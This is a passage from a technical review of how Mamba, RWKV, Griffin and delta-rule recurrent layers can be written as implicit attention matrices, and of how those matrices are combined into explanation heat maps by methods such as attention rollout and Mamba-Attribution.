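This works because the matrix is semiseparable. The blocks that connect different chunks have low rank, so $N$ numbers per channel can carry all the information that one chunk passes to later ones. If the chunk length is also $N$, the total computation stays on the order of $TN^2$, and nearly all of it is matrix multiplication. In Dao and Gu's benchmarks, this method was 2 to 8 times faster than Mamba's scan. It became faster than FlashAttention-2, an optimised implementation of softmax attention, at about 2,000 tokens and was six times faster at 16,000. These figures are for the layer alone. A whole Mamba-2 model may still train more slowly than a transformer on short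 texts, because half of a transformer's layers are simple feedforward layers that run very efficiently.

In the worked example, suppose the first two tokens form one chunk and the third forms another. The first chunk passes on the state $(1.5,\,1)$. The step for the third token decays this state by 0.8, reads $0.8\times(2\times1.5+1\times1)=3.2$ from it, and adds 6 from the third token itself. The matrix splits the 3.2 into 2.4 from the first token and 0.8 from the second, but the algorithm calculates only their sum. In general, the weights between tokens in different chunks correctly decompose the output, but the algorithm never computes them.

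### How Mamba-2 fits the theorem

The original Mamba does not satisfy the assumption of scalar decay, but Mamba-2 does, so all the channels in a head share one mask. Dao and Gu describe the change as slightly reducing expressive power in exchange for faster training. The faster algorithm also made larger states practical, and they tested states of up to 256 numbers, compared with 16 in earlier models.

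The gains seem to have outweighed the loss. On the Pile, a large collection of English text, a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 6.09, compared with 6.22 for a Mamba model of about the same size and 6.13 for a transformer. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The state size and block design also changed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of scalar decay. On a test of recalling pairs from earlier in the text, Mamba-2 did much better than Mamba even with states of the same size, but Dao and Gu could not say which change was responsible.

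The heads of a Mamba-2 layer are less independent than those of a transformer, which can each match queries to keys in entirely different ways. In the basic design, Mamba-2 heads share one set of queries and keys, like the channels of the original Mamba, so they weigh the same matches, but over different spans of text. Each head has its own values. Dao and Gu tried other arrangements in models with about 125 million parameters. Sharing keys and values while giving each head its own queries, which is common in transformers, raised perplexity from 11.66 to 12.62.

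### One mask or many

In the original Mamba, no single factor can move to the front of the product. A channel's matrix is a sum of N terms, the inner attention matrices of Ali and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues point out that each term is masked attention by itself:

$$\alpha=\sum_{m=1}^{N}L^{(m)}\circ\big(C^{(m)}B^{(m)\top}\big).$$

Here $C^{(m)}$ and $B^{(m)}$ contain the $m$-th entry of every query and every key, respectively. With N = 16, a Mamba channel is the sum of 16 very small attention heads, each with its own mask.

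Hu and colleagues also found a way to write the same matrix with only one mask, provided that no decay is exactly zero. They multiply each query by all the decays from the start of the text up to that token, and divide each key in the same way:

$$C'_i[m]=C_i[m]\prod_{k\le i}A_k[m],\qquad B'_j[m]=\frac{B_j[m]}{\prod_{k\le j}A_k[m]}.$$

The paper's printed formulas swap the letters B and C. In the product $C_i'^{\top}B'_j$, the decays up to token $j$ cancel, leaving the correct decays, so the mask consists of ones. Mamba's decays are exponentials and never reach zero, so this cancellation works for every Mamba layer. This raises the question of whether a Mamba channel is a single attention head after all.

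In the worked example, the running products are 1, 0.5 and 0.4. The third token's query changes from $(2,1)$ to $(0.8,0.4)$, and the second token's key changes from $(0,1)$ to $(0,2)$. Their score is still 0.8. However, the new query combines the decays of the second and third tokens, and in a long text it would combine those of every token so far, so it no longer represents a single token. The keys can also become too large to compute. If a number in the state keeps 20% of its content at each step, then after 60 tokens the new keys are about $10^{42}$ times larger than the old ones, which is more than 32-bit arithmetic can represent.

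Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, shows that this kind of rewriting proves little, because it works for every recurrence with invertible transitions, diagonal or not, if queries and keys may depend on all the text up to that point. Rochau therefore requires each query, key and decay to come from a single token, by the same rule at every position. Under this condition, a recurrence is exactly masked linear attention if and only if one fixed change of coordinates makes all its transitions diagonal. It may need up to N different masks. Mamba, RetNet and the recurrence in Griffin all have transitions that can be made diagonal in this way.

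If a decay can be exactly zero, a single mask may not be enough, even when queries and keys are unrestricted. Hu and colleagues consider a layer that copies every input to its output and also adds the first input to the last output. A state with two numbers can do this, with one number holding the first token until the end and the other resetting at every step. A single mask would have to let the first token through to the last output, so none of its decays could be zero. The queries and keys would then have to cancel every other connection between tokens, which takes at least T − 1 numbers per query for a text of T tokens, however small the original state.

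They also give the exact condition. A column of the matrix counts as new if its part from the diagonal down is not a linear combination of the same rows in the columns to its left. One mask with N numbers per query and key is enough if and only if the nonzero entries fall into blocks along the diagonal with at most N new columns each. The copying layer on four tokens has three new columns in one block, which is too many for N = 2. Mamba can only approximate such cases because its decays stay above zero.

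### Other masks and layers without one

*Mamba-3* (2026) keeps the form $(L\circ CB^\top)X$ and changes the mask. Each step writes a blend of the current token and the previous one, so every token enters the state twice. The mask becomes the product of the usual decay mask and a matrix with two diagonal bands. Following the update rule as Rochau states it, the decay factor for token $j$ in any later output is multiplied by

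$$\lambda_j\Delta_j+(1-\lambda_{j+1})\Delta_{j+1},$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and the layer computes it from the token, like $\Delta$. The second term belongs to the next token. How strongly a token enters the state therefore depends partly on the token that follows it, which was not the case in Mamba or Mamba-2.

Delta-rule layers, which several of the large hybrid models use, generally fall outside the duality. Their transitions are matrices that do not commute, so the order of multiplication matters. Rochau's test for this swaps two tokens that lie between a source and a receiver. In masked linear attention, the swap cannot change the weight between the source and the receiver, because scalars can be multiplied in any order ($0.5\times0.8 = 0.8\times0.5$). If the weight does change, the layer is not masked linear attention with any finite number of masks.

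In a delta-rule layer, the weight between two tokens can depend on the order of the tokens between them. Suppose a source writes $(1,0)$ into the state and the receiver reads the second number. Two tokens lie between them, and each removes the part of the state that points along its own key. One key is $(1,0)$ and the other points halfway between the two axes. If the token with key $(1,0)$ comes first, it erases what the source wrote, and the weight is 0. If it comes second, the other token has already changed the state to $(0.5,-0.5)$, so only the first number is erased and the weight is −0.5. Unrolling the layer still gives an exact matrix, but its entries do not separate into a match between two tokens and a decay factor.

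### Why softmax attention stays outside

Hu and colleagues use a table of scores to show why the duality cannot include softmax. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is $i\times j$, so every row is a multiple of $(1,2,3,\dots)$ and the rank is 1. After the exponential, the rows become $(e,e^2,e^3,\dots)$, $(e^2,e^4,e^6,\dots)$ and so on, which are linearly independent, and they remain so when each row is divided by its sum. The blocks below the diagonal also have full rank, and the largest has about T/2 rows and columns. A recurrence that produced this matrix would need at least about T/2 numbers in its state, so no fixed size would be enough for texts of every length. Softmax attention avoids the problem by storing every past key and value.

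Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *RNN as Linear Transformer*, use rank to place Mamba-2 between softmax and linear attention. They argue that a learned mask can have a higher rank than a mask of ones, which would give Mamba-2's matrix a higher rank than linear attention's. This fails for the blocks they compare, because each off-diagonal block of a scalar-decay mask has rank at most 1. The product of decays splits there just as it does in the proof of semiseparability. With queries and keys of equal length, Mamba-2 and linear attention therefore have the same upper limit on rank. Yang and colleagues did find that Mamba's image features were clearer than those of linear attention, but something other than a higher limit on rank must explain this, perhaps the decay itself.

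Imitating softmax did not help Mamba-2 much either. Dao and Gu replaced its activation function on the queries and keys with several designed to approximate the exponential. Perplexity in the small models ranged from 11.57 to 12.21, compared with 11.66 for the default and 11.58 with no activation function. Restoring the denominator made most variants unstable.

### Exact weights and useful weights

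The duality makes it possible to divide a weight into content match and decay, and one experiment suggests that this matters in practice. In *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*, researchers at NVIDIA discarded three quarters of the video tokens in a model that combines Mamba and attention layers, using a score for how relevant each token was to the user's question. Scoring tokens by content match alone worked much better than scoring them by the size of the exact weight from the video token to the question's tokens. With the exact weight, average accuracy on three video benchmarks fell by up to 8.1 points from a baseline of about 62, depending on which Mamba layers took part in the selection. With content match alone, accuracy fell by at most 2.3 points in the main experiments without retraining.

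The researchers explain that the product of decays can push the weights of early video frames close to zero, however relevant those frames are. The weights are still correct, because the early frames add almost nothing to that layer's outputs at the question. But a frame can also affect the answer through an attention layer, or through a later frame that picked up its content before it decayed. A good choice of tokens depends on all these routes, and a weight in one layer measures only one step of one route. The content match is closer to what a token would contribute if nothing had decayed. It isn't an actual contribution to any output, but in this model it happened to be the better guide for choosing tokens.

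The theorem also covers only the recurrence. In Mamba-2, a short convolution runs before the recurrence and acts on the queries, keys and values, so column $j$ of the SSD matrix represents a mixture of token $j$ and the few tokens just before it.

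## Adding gates, convolutions and other architectures

The S6-only map leaves out the convolution, activation and gate around the recurrence. Wolf and colleagues include them in a larger matrix, the whole-layer map, and use the same approach for RWKV, Griffin and other gated linear RNNs. Some of the added steps are nonlinear and can be turned into matrices in more than one way.

### From the recurrence to the whole layer

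Wolf and colleagues set aside the linear layers at the start and end of the Mamba block, because these mix channels but not tokens. For one channel, with $x$ now standing for its values before the convolution, this leaves

$$y=\hat z\odot\mathrm{S6}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathrm{Conv}(x))\big).$$

Each operation then becomes a matrix with L rows and L columns. The convolution adds up the current token and the few before it with fixed weights, so shifted copies of those weights form the rows of a matrix $M$. SiLU multiplies each number $c$ by $\mathrm{sigmoid}(c)$. Wolf and colleagues compute these sigmoids for the given input and put them on the diagonal of a matrix $Z$. The recurrence is $\alpha$, as before. The gate multiplies each token's output by one number, so its values go on the diagonal of another matrix, $W'$. Together,

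$$y=Hx,\qquad H=W'\alpha ZM.$$

In the earlier three-token example, the last row of $\alpha$ was $(0.8,\,3.2,\,-2)$. If the channel's inputs are 2.2, −1.1 and −0.55, and the convolution adds half of the previous token to each token, the convolution's outputs are 2.2, 0 and −1.1, with sigmoids of about 0.9, 0.5 and 0.25. Multiplying the row by $Z$ gives $(0.72,\,1.6,\,-0.5)$, and then by $M$ gives $(1.52,\,1.35,\,-0.5)$. A gate of 0.5 at the last token halves the row to $(0.76,\,0.675,\,-0.25)$. The three tokens then contribute about 1.67, −0.74 and 0.14 to an output of 1.07.

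The S6-only map would show no contribution from the second position, because the recurrence receives a zero there. But that zero is the sum of 1.1 from the first token and −1.1 from the second, and the whole-layer map shows the two contributions separately.

The gate, by contrast, only scales whole rows, like the gate in a single round of Hyena. It affects an explanation only when someone combines several channels or layers, because a channel whose gate is nearly closed then contributes little.

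Mamba-2 adds a normalisation after the gate, which divides each token's vector by the root mean square of its components. Once the layer has computed these divisors, the normalisation is one more diagonal matrix, $N$, and the map becomes $H=NW'\alpha ZM$. Wolf and colleagues' formula for $N$ has one entry per head, but a map from tokens to tokens needs one per token, as in Pitorro and Treviso's account of Mamba-2. The formula also subtracts the mean before squaring, which root-mean-square normalisation does not do. The divisor depends on what the source tokens contributed. If one token supplied most of the vector, removing it would shrink the divisor and enlarge the contributions of all the others, but $H$ keeps the divisor fixed.

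The map leaves out the biases. Mamba's convolution adds a learned constant that belongs to no token but passes through the activation, the recurrence and the gate, so $Hx$ differs from the true output by the constant's contribution. The map also leaves out the outer linear layers, which has a larger effect on what the entries mean. Each number in the block's final output is a weighted sum over all inner channels, so an entry of $H$ describes a contribution to one inner channel, not to the block's output.

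### Many matrices give the same output

As with the S6-only map, each row of $H$ is only one of infinitely many that give the same output. It is even possible to write one down without knowing anything about the layer, by multiplying the input by a suitable constant:

$$\text{row}_i=\frac{y_i}{x_1^2+\dots+x_i^2}\,(x_1,\dots,x_i).$$

In the example, this row is about $(0.37,\,-0.18,\,-0.09)$ and also gives an output of 1.07. The tokens now contribute 0.81, 0.20 and 0.05, so the second token's contribution is positive instead of negative. This matrix depends on the input, as Wolf and colleagues require of an attention model. A matrix can therefore reproduce the output exactly and depend on the input without being an explanation.

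The whole-layer map is better justified than this because each of its factors corresponds to a step in the layer. The convolution is linear, so $M$ is uniquely determined. The recurrence is linear in its content once the coefficients are fixed. The activation, however, can reasonably be represented by several different matrices. Suppose the convolution adds 2 from the previous token to −1 from the current one. The sum is 1, and SiLU turns it into 0.73.

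| Treatment of the activation | Previous token | Current token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid of the sum, applied to both terms | 1.46 | −0.73 | 0.73 |
| SiLU applied to each term separately | 1.76 | −0.27 | 1.49 |
| Slope of SiLU at the sum | 1.86 | −0.93 | 0.93 |

Wolf and colleagues use the sigmoid. Pitorro and Treviso apply SiLU to each term, because a nonlinear function of a sum does not split into parts that belong to single tokens. This was the most accurate approximation they tried, but the parts don't add up to the true value. When they retrained Mamba without this activation, their decomposition became exact and performance stayed about the same. The slope would be the natural choice for predicting the effect of a small change in a token.

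The justification for the sigmoid is that it equals the average slope of SiLU when the convolution's output moves from zero to its current value. A different starting point gives a different slope. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds an explanation method on such average slopes, taking the starting point from a second run of the model in which some of the prompt is masked.

The whole-layer map and Liang and colleagues' method also treat gates differently. Suppose the recurrence outputs 4 and the gate is 0.5, so their product is 2. The whole-layer map attributes all of the 2 to the tokens that contributed to the recurrence. Liang and colleagues split the change in a product equally between its two factors. If both factors were zero in the masked run, they would assign 1 to the recurrence and 1 to the gate, which the receiving token computes. Both attributions sum to 2, so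 choosing between them requires evidence about the model's behaviour.

### What the component ablation supports

Wolf and colleagues offer some evidence by leaving components out of the map. They explained the predictions of a small Vision Mamba model and compared the highlighted regions with the outlines of objects in ImageNet pictures. The main score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together, averaged and given as a percentage.

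| Components in the map | mIoU | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62.51 | 79.60 |
| All except the activation | 62.41 | 79.32 |
| All except the gate | 55.78 | 75.11 |
| All except the convolution | 50.64 | 70.01 |
| Recurrence only | 53.19 | 72.39 |

Leaving out only the convolution gave a worse score than using the recurrence alone, so each component's effect depends on which others are included. Adding the gate raised mIoU by 6.7 points when the convolution was in the map, but adding the gate and the activation without the convolution lowered it by 2.6 points. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the convolution and the gate are both crucial, but in this experiment the gate helped only alongside the convolution. They also found that adding the gate to the RWKV map improved its results in masking tests on film reviews.

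The activation changed the score by 0.1 points, which is too small to interpret. The recurrence-only map scores 53.19 in this table but 54.24 in the paper's main comparison, where it is listed as the method of Ali and colleagues, so differences of about a point may come from details of the procedure. The ablation therefore does not support putting the sigmoid on a diagonal over treating the activation in some other way.

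The gain from the convolution could come from better capturing which patches the model relied on, or just from smoothing. Wolf and colleagues observe that the convolution smooths the map, and a map that spreads its weights over neighbouring patches may fill an object's outline better regardless of which patches the model relied on. Blurring a recurrence-only map with an arbitrary filter of the same width would help separate the two explanations, but the ablation does not include this comparison.

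### RWKV-4 and Griffin

The recurrence in RWKV-4 divides by its own denominator, so its matrix looks more like softmax attention than Mamba's does. In each channel, token $j$ has a value $v_j$ and a key $k_j$, which is a single number here. The output of the central operation, called WKV, is

$$y_i=\frac{\sum_{j<i}e^{k_j-(i-1-j)w}\,v_j+e^{u+k_i}v_i}{\sum_{m<i}e^{k_m-(i-1-m)w}+e^{u+k_i}},$$

where $w$ is a learned decay rate and $u$ a learned bonus for the current token. Writing $D_i$ for the denominator, the weights are the factors in front of the values:

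$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{k_j-(i-1-j)w}}{D_i}\ \text{ for } j<i,\qquad \alpha_{ii}=\frac{e^{u+k_i}}{D_i}.$$

The matrix printed by Wolf and colleagues has inconsistent indices and uses the receiving token's key where it should use the source token's. If the matrix is taken literally, the keys cancel, and the weight of an earlier token depends only on its distance from the receiving token. The WKV formula itself is correct. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the recurrences for RWKV-4's numerator and denominator, which lead to the weights above.

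Suppose the decay halves a contribution at each step, the bonus is zero, and the exponentials of the three keys are 4, 1 and 1. At the third token, the terms in the denominator are 2, 1 and 1, so the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the values are 3, 1 and 2, the output is 2.25. The recurrence gives the same output. Before the third token, its numerator is 7 and its denominator is 3. The third token adds 2 to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which gives $9/4 = 2.25$.

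The weights are positive and each row sums to one, but there is no query. The ratio between the weights of two earlier tokens is the same for every later token, because both decay by the same factor at each step. The receiving token therefore can't change the relative weights of earlier tokens within a channel, though it can still favor some of them by gating channels differently. The layer multiplies the WKV output by a gate $\sigma(r_i)$, where $r_i$ is a projection of the receiving token and the one before it, so Wolf and colleagues write the whole layer as $\mathrm{diag}(\sigma(r))\,\alpha$.

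This formula leaves out one step that mixes tokens. RWKV blends each token with the previous one before computing keys and values, and Wolf and colleagues ignore this blend for the values to simplify the formula. Including it would mean multiplying on the right by a matrix with two nonzero diagonals, much like $M$ in Mamba. The omission could be significant, given how much the convolution mattered in the ablation.

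Griffin needs no such simplification. It has a convolution, a gate and a recurrence with one number per channel:

$$h_t=a_th_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-a_t^2}\;\eta_t x_t.$$

The decay $a_t$ and the input gate $\eta_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the current token. Unrolling the recurrence gives $\alpha_{ij}=a_i\cdots a_{j+1}\sqrt{1-a_j^2}\,\eta_j$, and the whole-layer map is $W'\alpha M$. There is no activation between the convolution and the recurrence, so the map has no $Z$ and we don't have to choose how to treat SiLU. Because of the square root, a token that makes the state forget more is also written to it more strongly. The square root is 0.44 for a token with a decay of 0.9 and 0.87 for one with a decay of 0.5. As in RWKV-4, no later token can change the ratio between the weights of two earlier tokens within a channel.

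Wolf and colleagues treat two further layers in an appendix. RetNet has ordinary queries and keys with a constant decay for each head. By the formula they quote, the first head's decay is 0.984, which halves a contribution every 44 tokens, and the eighth head's takes about 5,700 tokens to do the same. HGRN, short for hierarchically gated recurrent network, has one number per channel, like Griffin, but applies SiLU to the content before writing it. With $f_t$ for its forget gate, the recurrences compare as follows:

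| Layer | Weight of an earlier token $j$ in output $i$ | Matrices that Wolf and colleagues add |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | $C_iA_i\cdots A_{j+1}B_j$ | Gate, activation, convolution |
| RWKV-4 | $e^{k_j-(i-1-j)w}/D_i$ | Gate |
| Griffin | $a_i\cdots a_{j+1}\sqrt{1-a_j^2}\,\eta_j$ | Gate, convolution |
| RetNet | $\gamma^{\,i-j}\,q_i^\top k_j$ | Gate, normalisation |
| HGRN | $f_i\cdots f_{j+1}\,\eta_j$ | Gate, activation |

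RWKV-5 removed the denominator and expanded the state to many numbers per channel. RWKV-6 kept both changes and made the decay depend on the input, so its matrix resembles Mamba's more than RWKV-4's.

### Delta-rule layers

In all these recurrences, the decay acts on each number in the state separately. Delta-rule layers instead multiply the state by a full matrix at each token. Three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5 are delta-rule layers of a type called Gated DeltaNet, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning.

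In the basic version, DeltaNet, a write strength $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the value stored under the current key each token replaces:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}\big(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^\top\big)+\beta_tv_tk_t^\top,\qquad y_t=S_tq_t.$$

The unrolling works as before, except that the matrices have to stay in order. The weight of the value $v_j$ in output $i$ is

$$\alpha_{ij}=\beta_j\,k_j^\top\big(I-\beta_{j+1}k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^\top\big)\cdots\big(I-\beta_ik_ik_i^\top\big)\,q_i.$$

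This single number applies to every channel of the value, so each head has one map. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) unrolls the state in the same way. Its formula for an entry of the matrix omits the write strength $\beta_j$, but the matrix version that follows includes the write strengths. The factor belongs in the entry formula too, because the output for a text with a single token is $\beta_1(k_1^\top q_1)v_1$.

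Computing the whole matrix by their formula requires inverting another matrix. This takes time that grows with the cube of the text's length, so they avoid it in training. A single row takes much less time. The calculation starts with $r=q_i$ and goes backwards through the tokens. At each token, the weight is $\alpha_{ij}=\beta_jk_j^\top r$, and $r$ then becomes $r-\alpha_{ij}k_j$. Each token therefore subtracts the part of the query it has matched, so earlier tokens can match only what remains.

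Suppose three tokens have full write strength, values 3, 1 and 2, and keys $(1,0)$, $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(0,1)$. The last token's query is $(1,0)$, which is orthogonal to the third key, so the third weight is 0. The second weight is 0.6, which leaves $r=(0.64,\,-0.48)$, so the first weight is 0.64. The output is $0.64\times3+0.6\times1=2.52$. In ordinary linear attention the first token would have a weight of 1, but here the second token has overwritten part of it. If the first token's key were $(0,1)$, its weight would be −0.48, even though that key is orthogonal to the query.

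The same layer has another exact attention matrix. Yang, Wang and colleagues show that DeltaNet is ordinary linear attention if one replaces each value with the correction the layer actually writes. In the example, the corrections are 3, −0.8 and 2.64, and the weights are the matches between query and keys, 1, 0.6 and 0. The output is again 2.52, but the second token now contributes −0.48 instead of 0.6. Its correction is negative because the state already held 1.8 for its key and the new value was only 1. The version with original values seems better for tracing content to its source, because a correction mixes a token's own value with what earlier tokens wrote. The correction is the right quantity for studying what changed in the state at that token.

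### Gated versions and RWKV-7

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added a decay $a_t$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the whole state, because DeltaNet has no quick way to clear it. As in Mamba-2, the scalar decays factor out, so the weight of token $j$ is the DeltaNet weight times $a_{j+1}\cdots a_i$. With decays of 0.5 and 0.8 at the second and third tokens, the weights in the example fall from 0.64 and 0.6 to 0.256 and 0.48. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes the drawback of this decay as a loss of selectivity, since it shrinks everything in the state, not only what is stored under one key.

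*cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) describes Gated DeltaProduct, which makes more than one delta-rule update per token. Each update has its own key and value, so the implicit attention matrix needs several columns for each token.

RWKV-7 generalises the update. Its transition matrix is

$$G_t=\mathrm{diag}(w_t)-\hat\kappa_t\,(a_t\odot\hat\kappa_t)^\top,$$

where $w_t$ gives every number in a key its own decay and $a_t$ is now a vector of removal strengths. The removal key $\hat\kappa_t$ can differ from the key $\tilde k_t$ under which the layer writes the new value. With $r_i$ as the query, the unrolled sum in the paper by Peng and colleagues gives the weight

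$$\alpha_{ij}=\tilde k_j^\top G_{j+1}\cdots G_i\,r_i.$$

The layer restricts the decays to values above about 0.55, so fast erasure has to come from the removal term. It then normalises the result, adds a bonus for the current token and applies a gate. The normalisation subtracts the mean across a head's channels. Because these channels all share the same weights, this is equivalent to subtracting the mean from each value vector, so one matrix per head still suffices.

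A whole-layer map for a delta-rule model would follow the same pattern as Mamba's. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) describes a DeltaNet layer that passes queries, keys and values each through a convolution and SiLU, and normalises its output. Only the steps on the value path would become matrices, while the steps for queries and keys would affect the coefficients. The map would again have to represent SiLU either as a diagonal matrix of sigmoids or by one of the alternatives.

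### Tokens that only rearrange the state

Matrix transitions let a token rearrange the state as well as erase from it. For example, with a write strength of $\beta=2$ and a key of $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the factor $I-\beta kk^\top$ swaps the two numbers in a state. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh note that a write strength of up to 2 helps DeltaNet track a changing situation, and Peng and colleagues prove that one layer of RWKV-7 can follow five objects through a series of swaps.

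Suppose the first token writes a 3 into the first place, the second token swaps the places and has a value of zero, and the third token only reads from the second place. The output is 3. In the exact matrix, the whole output comes from the first token and the second contributes nothing. But without the swap the output would be 0, so the matrix misses a token that the output depends on, as in the counting example.

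Yang, Wang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that DeltaNet's matrix might interest researchers who study how recurrent models work. Recent work on explaining such layers has used other methods. *From Sparsity to Simplicity* (2026) replaces attention layers with simpler sequential ones and computes its interaction maps from gradients, on the grounds that the replacements have no explicit matrix. Gradients account for both a token's content and its effect on the coefficients. But the maps sum absolute values and average over many inputs, so they cannot show whether a token raised or lowered a particular output.

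Liang and colleagues trace contributions through the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5-9B. They compare the original run with one in which an end-of-text token replaces each token under study, and divide the change in the response's log-probability among those tokens. Within a layer, they pass the change back to the values, keys, queries and both gates, so a token that only rearranges the state can also receive credit. On 48 questions that require combining facts from a text, the top-ranked sentences, limited to 30% of the text, included every supporting fact in 96% of cases, compared with 58% for an earlier method, FlashTrace. They did not test a map with frozen coefficients, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from giving credit to keys and gates.

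## From thousands of matrices to one explanation

For a single image, the tiny Vision Mamba model produces more than 18,000 complete matrices, one for each channel in every layer and scan direction. A readable explanation needs one number per patch. To produce these numbers, Ali and colleagues average the matrices within each layer and multiply the averages across layers. Pitorro and Treviso first compute the vector that each token adds to a layer's output, then reduce that vector to a number.

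### Attention rollout in transformers

Above the first layer, the vector at each position contains information from many tokens, so a high weight on a position is not a high weight on the token that started there. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. With the skip connection, attention weights $W$ turn a layer's input $V$ into $V+WV=(W+I)V$. The rows of $W$ sum to one and those of $W+I$ to two, so they divide by two, and then multiply the layers together:

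$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12W^{(l)}+\tfrac12I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(n)}\cdots\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}.$$

Here $W^{(l)}$ is the average over the heads of layer $l$. Each entry of $R$ sums the weights of all paths from an input token to a final position, where the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word with an "unknown" marker and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, these changes had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the final layer's raw weights and 0.71 with rollout. The improvement was much smaller for a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, where the correlation with gradients rose from 0.09 to 0.13.

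They also warned that in causal models, early tokens can reach later positions by more paths. Suppose that every token in a three-token text attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. After two layers, rollout gives the first token 0.32 of the last position and the second token 0.24, although each layer weights the two equally. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can see. Mamba's decay favours recent tokens instead, so the net bias in a Mamba map is hard to predict.

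### Rollout with implicit attention matrices

For Mamba, Ali and colleagues replace the average over heads with an average over channels, $\bar\alpha^{(l)}$, and add the identity without dividing by two. They multiply the layers' matrices together and take the row of the classification token, whose final vector the model uses to choose a class. They then reshape that row into the grid of patches and enlarge it to get a heat map. For a language model, they use the last token's row instead.

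Take two patches followed by a classification token, and two layers with

$$I+\bar\alpha^{(1)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.5&1&0\\0.1&0.4&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad I+\bar\alpha^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.3&1&0\\0.2&0.5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first patch can reach the classification token in three ways. It can stay in place in layer 1 and move in layer 2 (0.2), move in layer 1 and then stay (0.1), or go through the second patch ($0.5\times0.5=0.25$). Its total is 0.55. The second patch gets $0.5+0.4=0.9$, so the heat map shows it as more important.

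The later layer's matrix has to be on the left of the product. Ali and colleagues write the product starting with layer 1. If layer 1 is the one nearest the input, that order would give the first patch 0.42, a total that includes a path through layer 2 before layer 1. The slip is probably only in the notation, since the transformer paper from which they adapted their second method numbers its layers backwards from the output.

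A more serious problem is the size of the identity. Softmax fixes the scale of the weights in a transformer, but nothing fixes it in Mamba. Suppose we multiply every read coefficient $C$ in both layers by ten, along with Mamba's direct shortcut from $x_i$ to $y_i$, and divide the output projection $W_o$ by ten. The model's outputs stay exactly the same, but the entries of $\bar\alpha$ become ten times larger while the identity is unchanged. The first patch's score becomes $2+1+25=28$ and the second's $5+4=9$, which reverses their order. Rollout can therefore rank the tokens differently in two models that behave identically. The whole-layer map has the same weakness because it also leaves out $W_o$.

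### Cancellation between channels

Averaging can also cancel out weights that have different signs. Mamba's channels share their queries and keys, so their weights can differ in sign only if the channels retain different parts of the state. Suppose the state has two numbers, and the match between a token and the classification token is 1 for the first number and −1 for the second. One channel retains 90% of the first number and none of the second, so its weight is 0.9. Another retains none of the first and 90% of the second, so its weight is −0.9.

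If the token's content is 1 in both channels, it adds 0.9 to one output and subtracts 0.9 from the other. A class score equal to the difference between the two outputs would rise by 1.8. But the two weights average to zero, so rollout shows no influence in this layer.

Ali and colleagues compared several ways of combining the channels, measuring how well each resulting map overlapped with the outlines of objects. Averaging the channels gave a mean intersection over union of 51.5. Multiplying them entry by entry gave 50.5, taking the largest value gave 48.7, and taking the smallest gave 34.7. Discarding the lowest 20% to 60% of scores before averaging lowered the result by about a point or less. They did not test an average of absolute weights, which would have prevented the cancellation, so the comparison doesn't show how much the cancellation lowered the result.

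### Adding the predicted class

Rollout gives the same map whichever class we ask about. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, objected to this, and also to its failure to separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Their method for transformers replaces each layer's weights with

$$\bar A^{(l)}=I+\mathbb{E}_h\big(\nabla A^{(l)}\odot R^{(l)}\big)^+,$$

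where $\mathbb{E}_h$ is the average over heads and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. The gradient $\nabla A$ measures how the class score would respond to a small change in each attention weight. $R$ now stands for relevance, which the method calculates by starting with 1 at the chosen class and working backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The layers then multiply as in rollout.

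This backward division can go wrong at a skip connection. If the two branches carry 1,000 and −999, their sum is 1, and a proportional division gives them relevances of 1,000 and −999. These add up correctly but are far larger than the other relevances, so Chefer and colleagues rescale them to keep each branch's total between zero and the amount being divided. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of visual explanations, calls such bookkeeping the method's main limitation. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) points out that the method's advantage over rollout is that gradients pass through all the later processing, including nonlinear steps.

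Ali and colleagues make two changes in their version, Mamba-Attribution. They replace the relevance scores with the implicit attention matrices themselves, because they found that this gave better maps. They also take the gradient at the block's output instead of at the matrix entries:

$$\beta^{(l)}=I+\Big(\mathbb{E}_d\big(\nabla\hat y'^{(l,d)}\big)\odot\mathbb{E}_d\big(\alpha^{(l,d)}\big)\Big)^+,$$

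where $\hat y'$ is the block's output before the skip connection and $d$ runs over channels.

The second change loses more than it seems to. For a channel in which $y_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}x_j$, the gradient of a class score $s$ with respect to a matrix entry is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial\alpha_{ij}}=\frac{\partial s}{\partial y_i}\,x_j.$$

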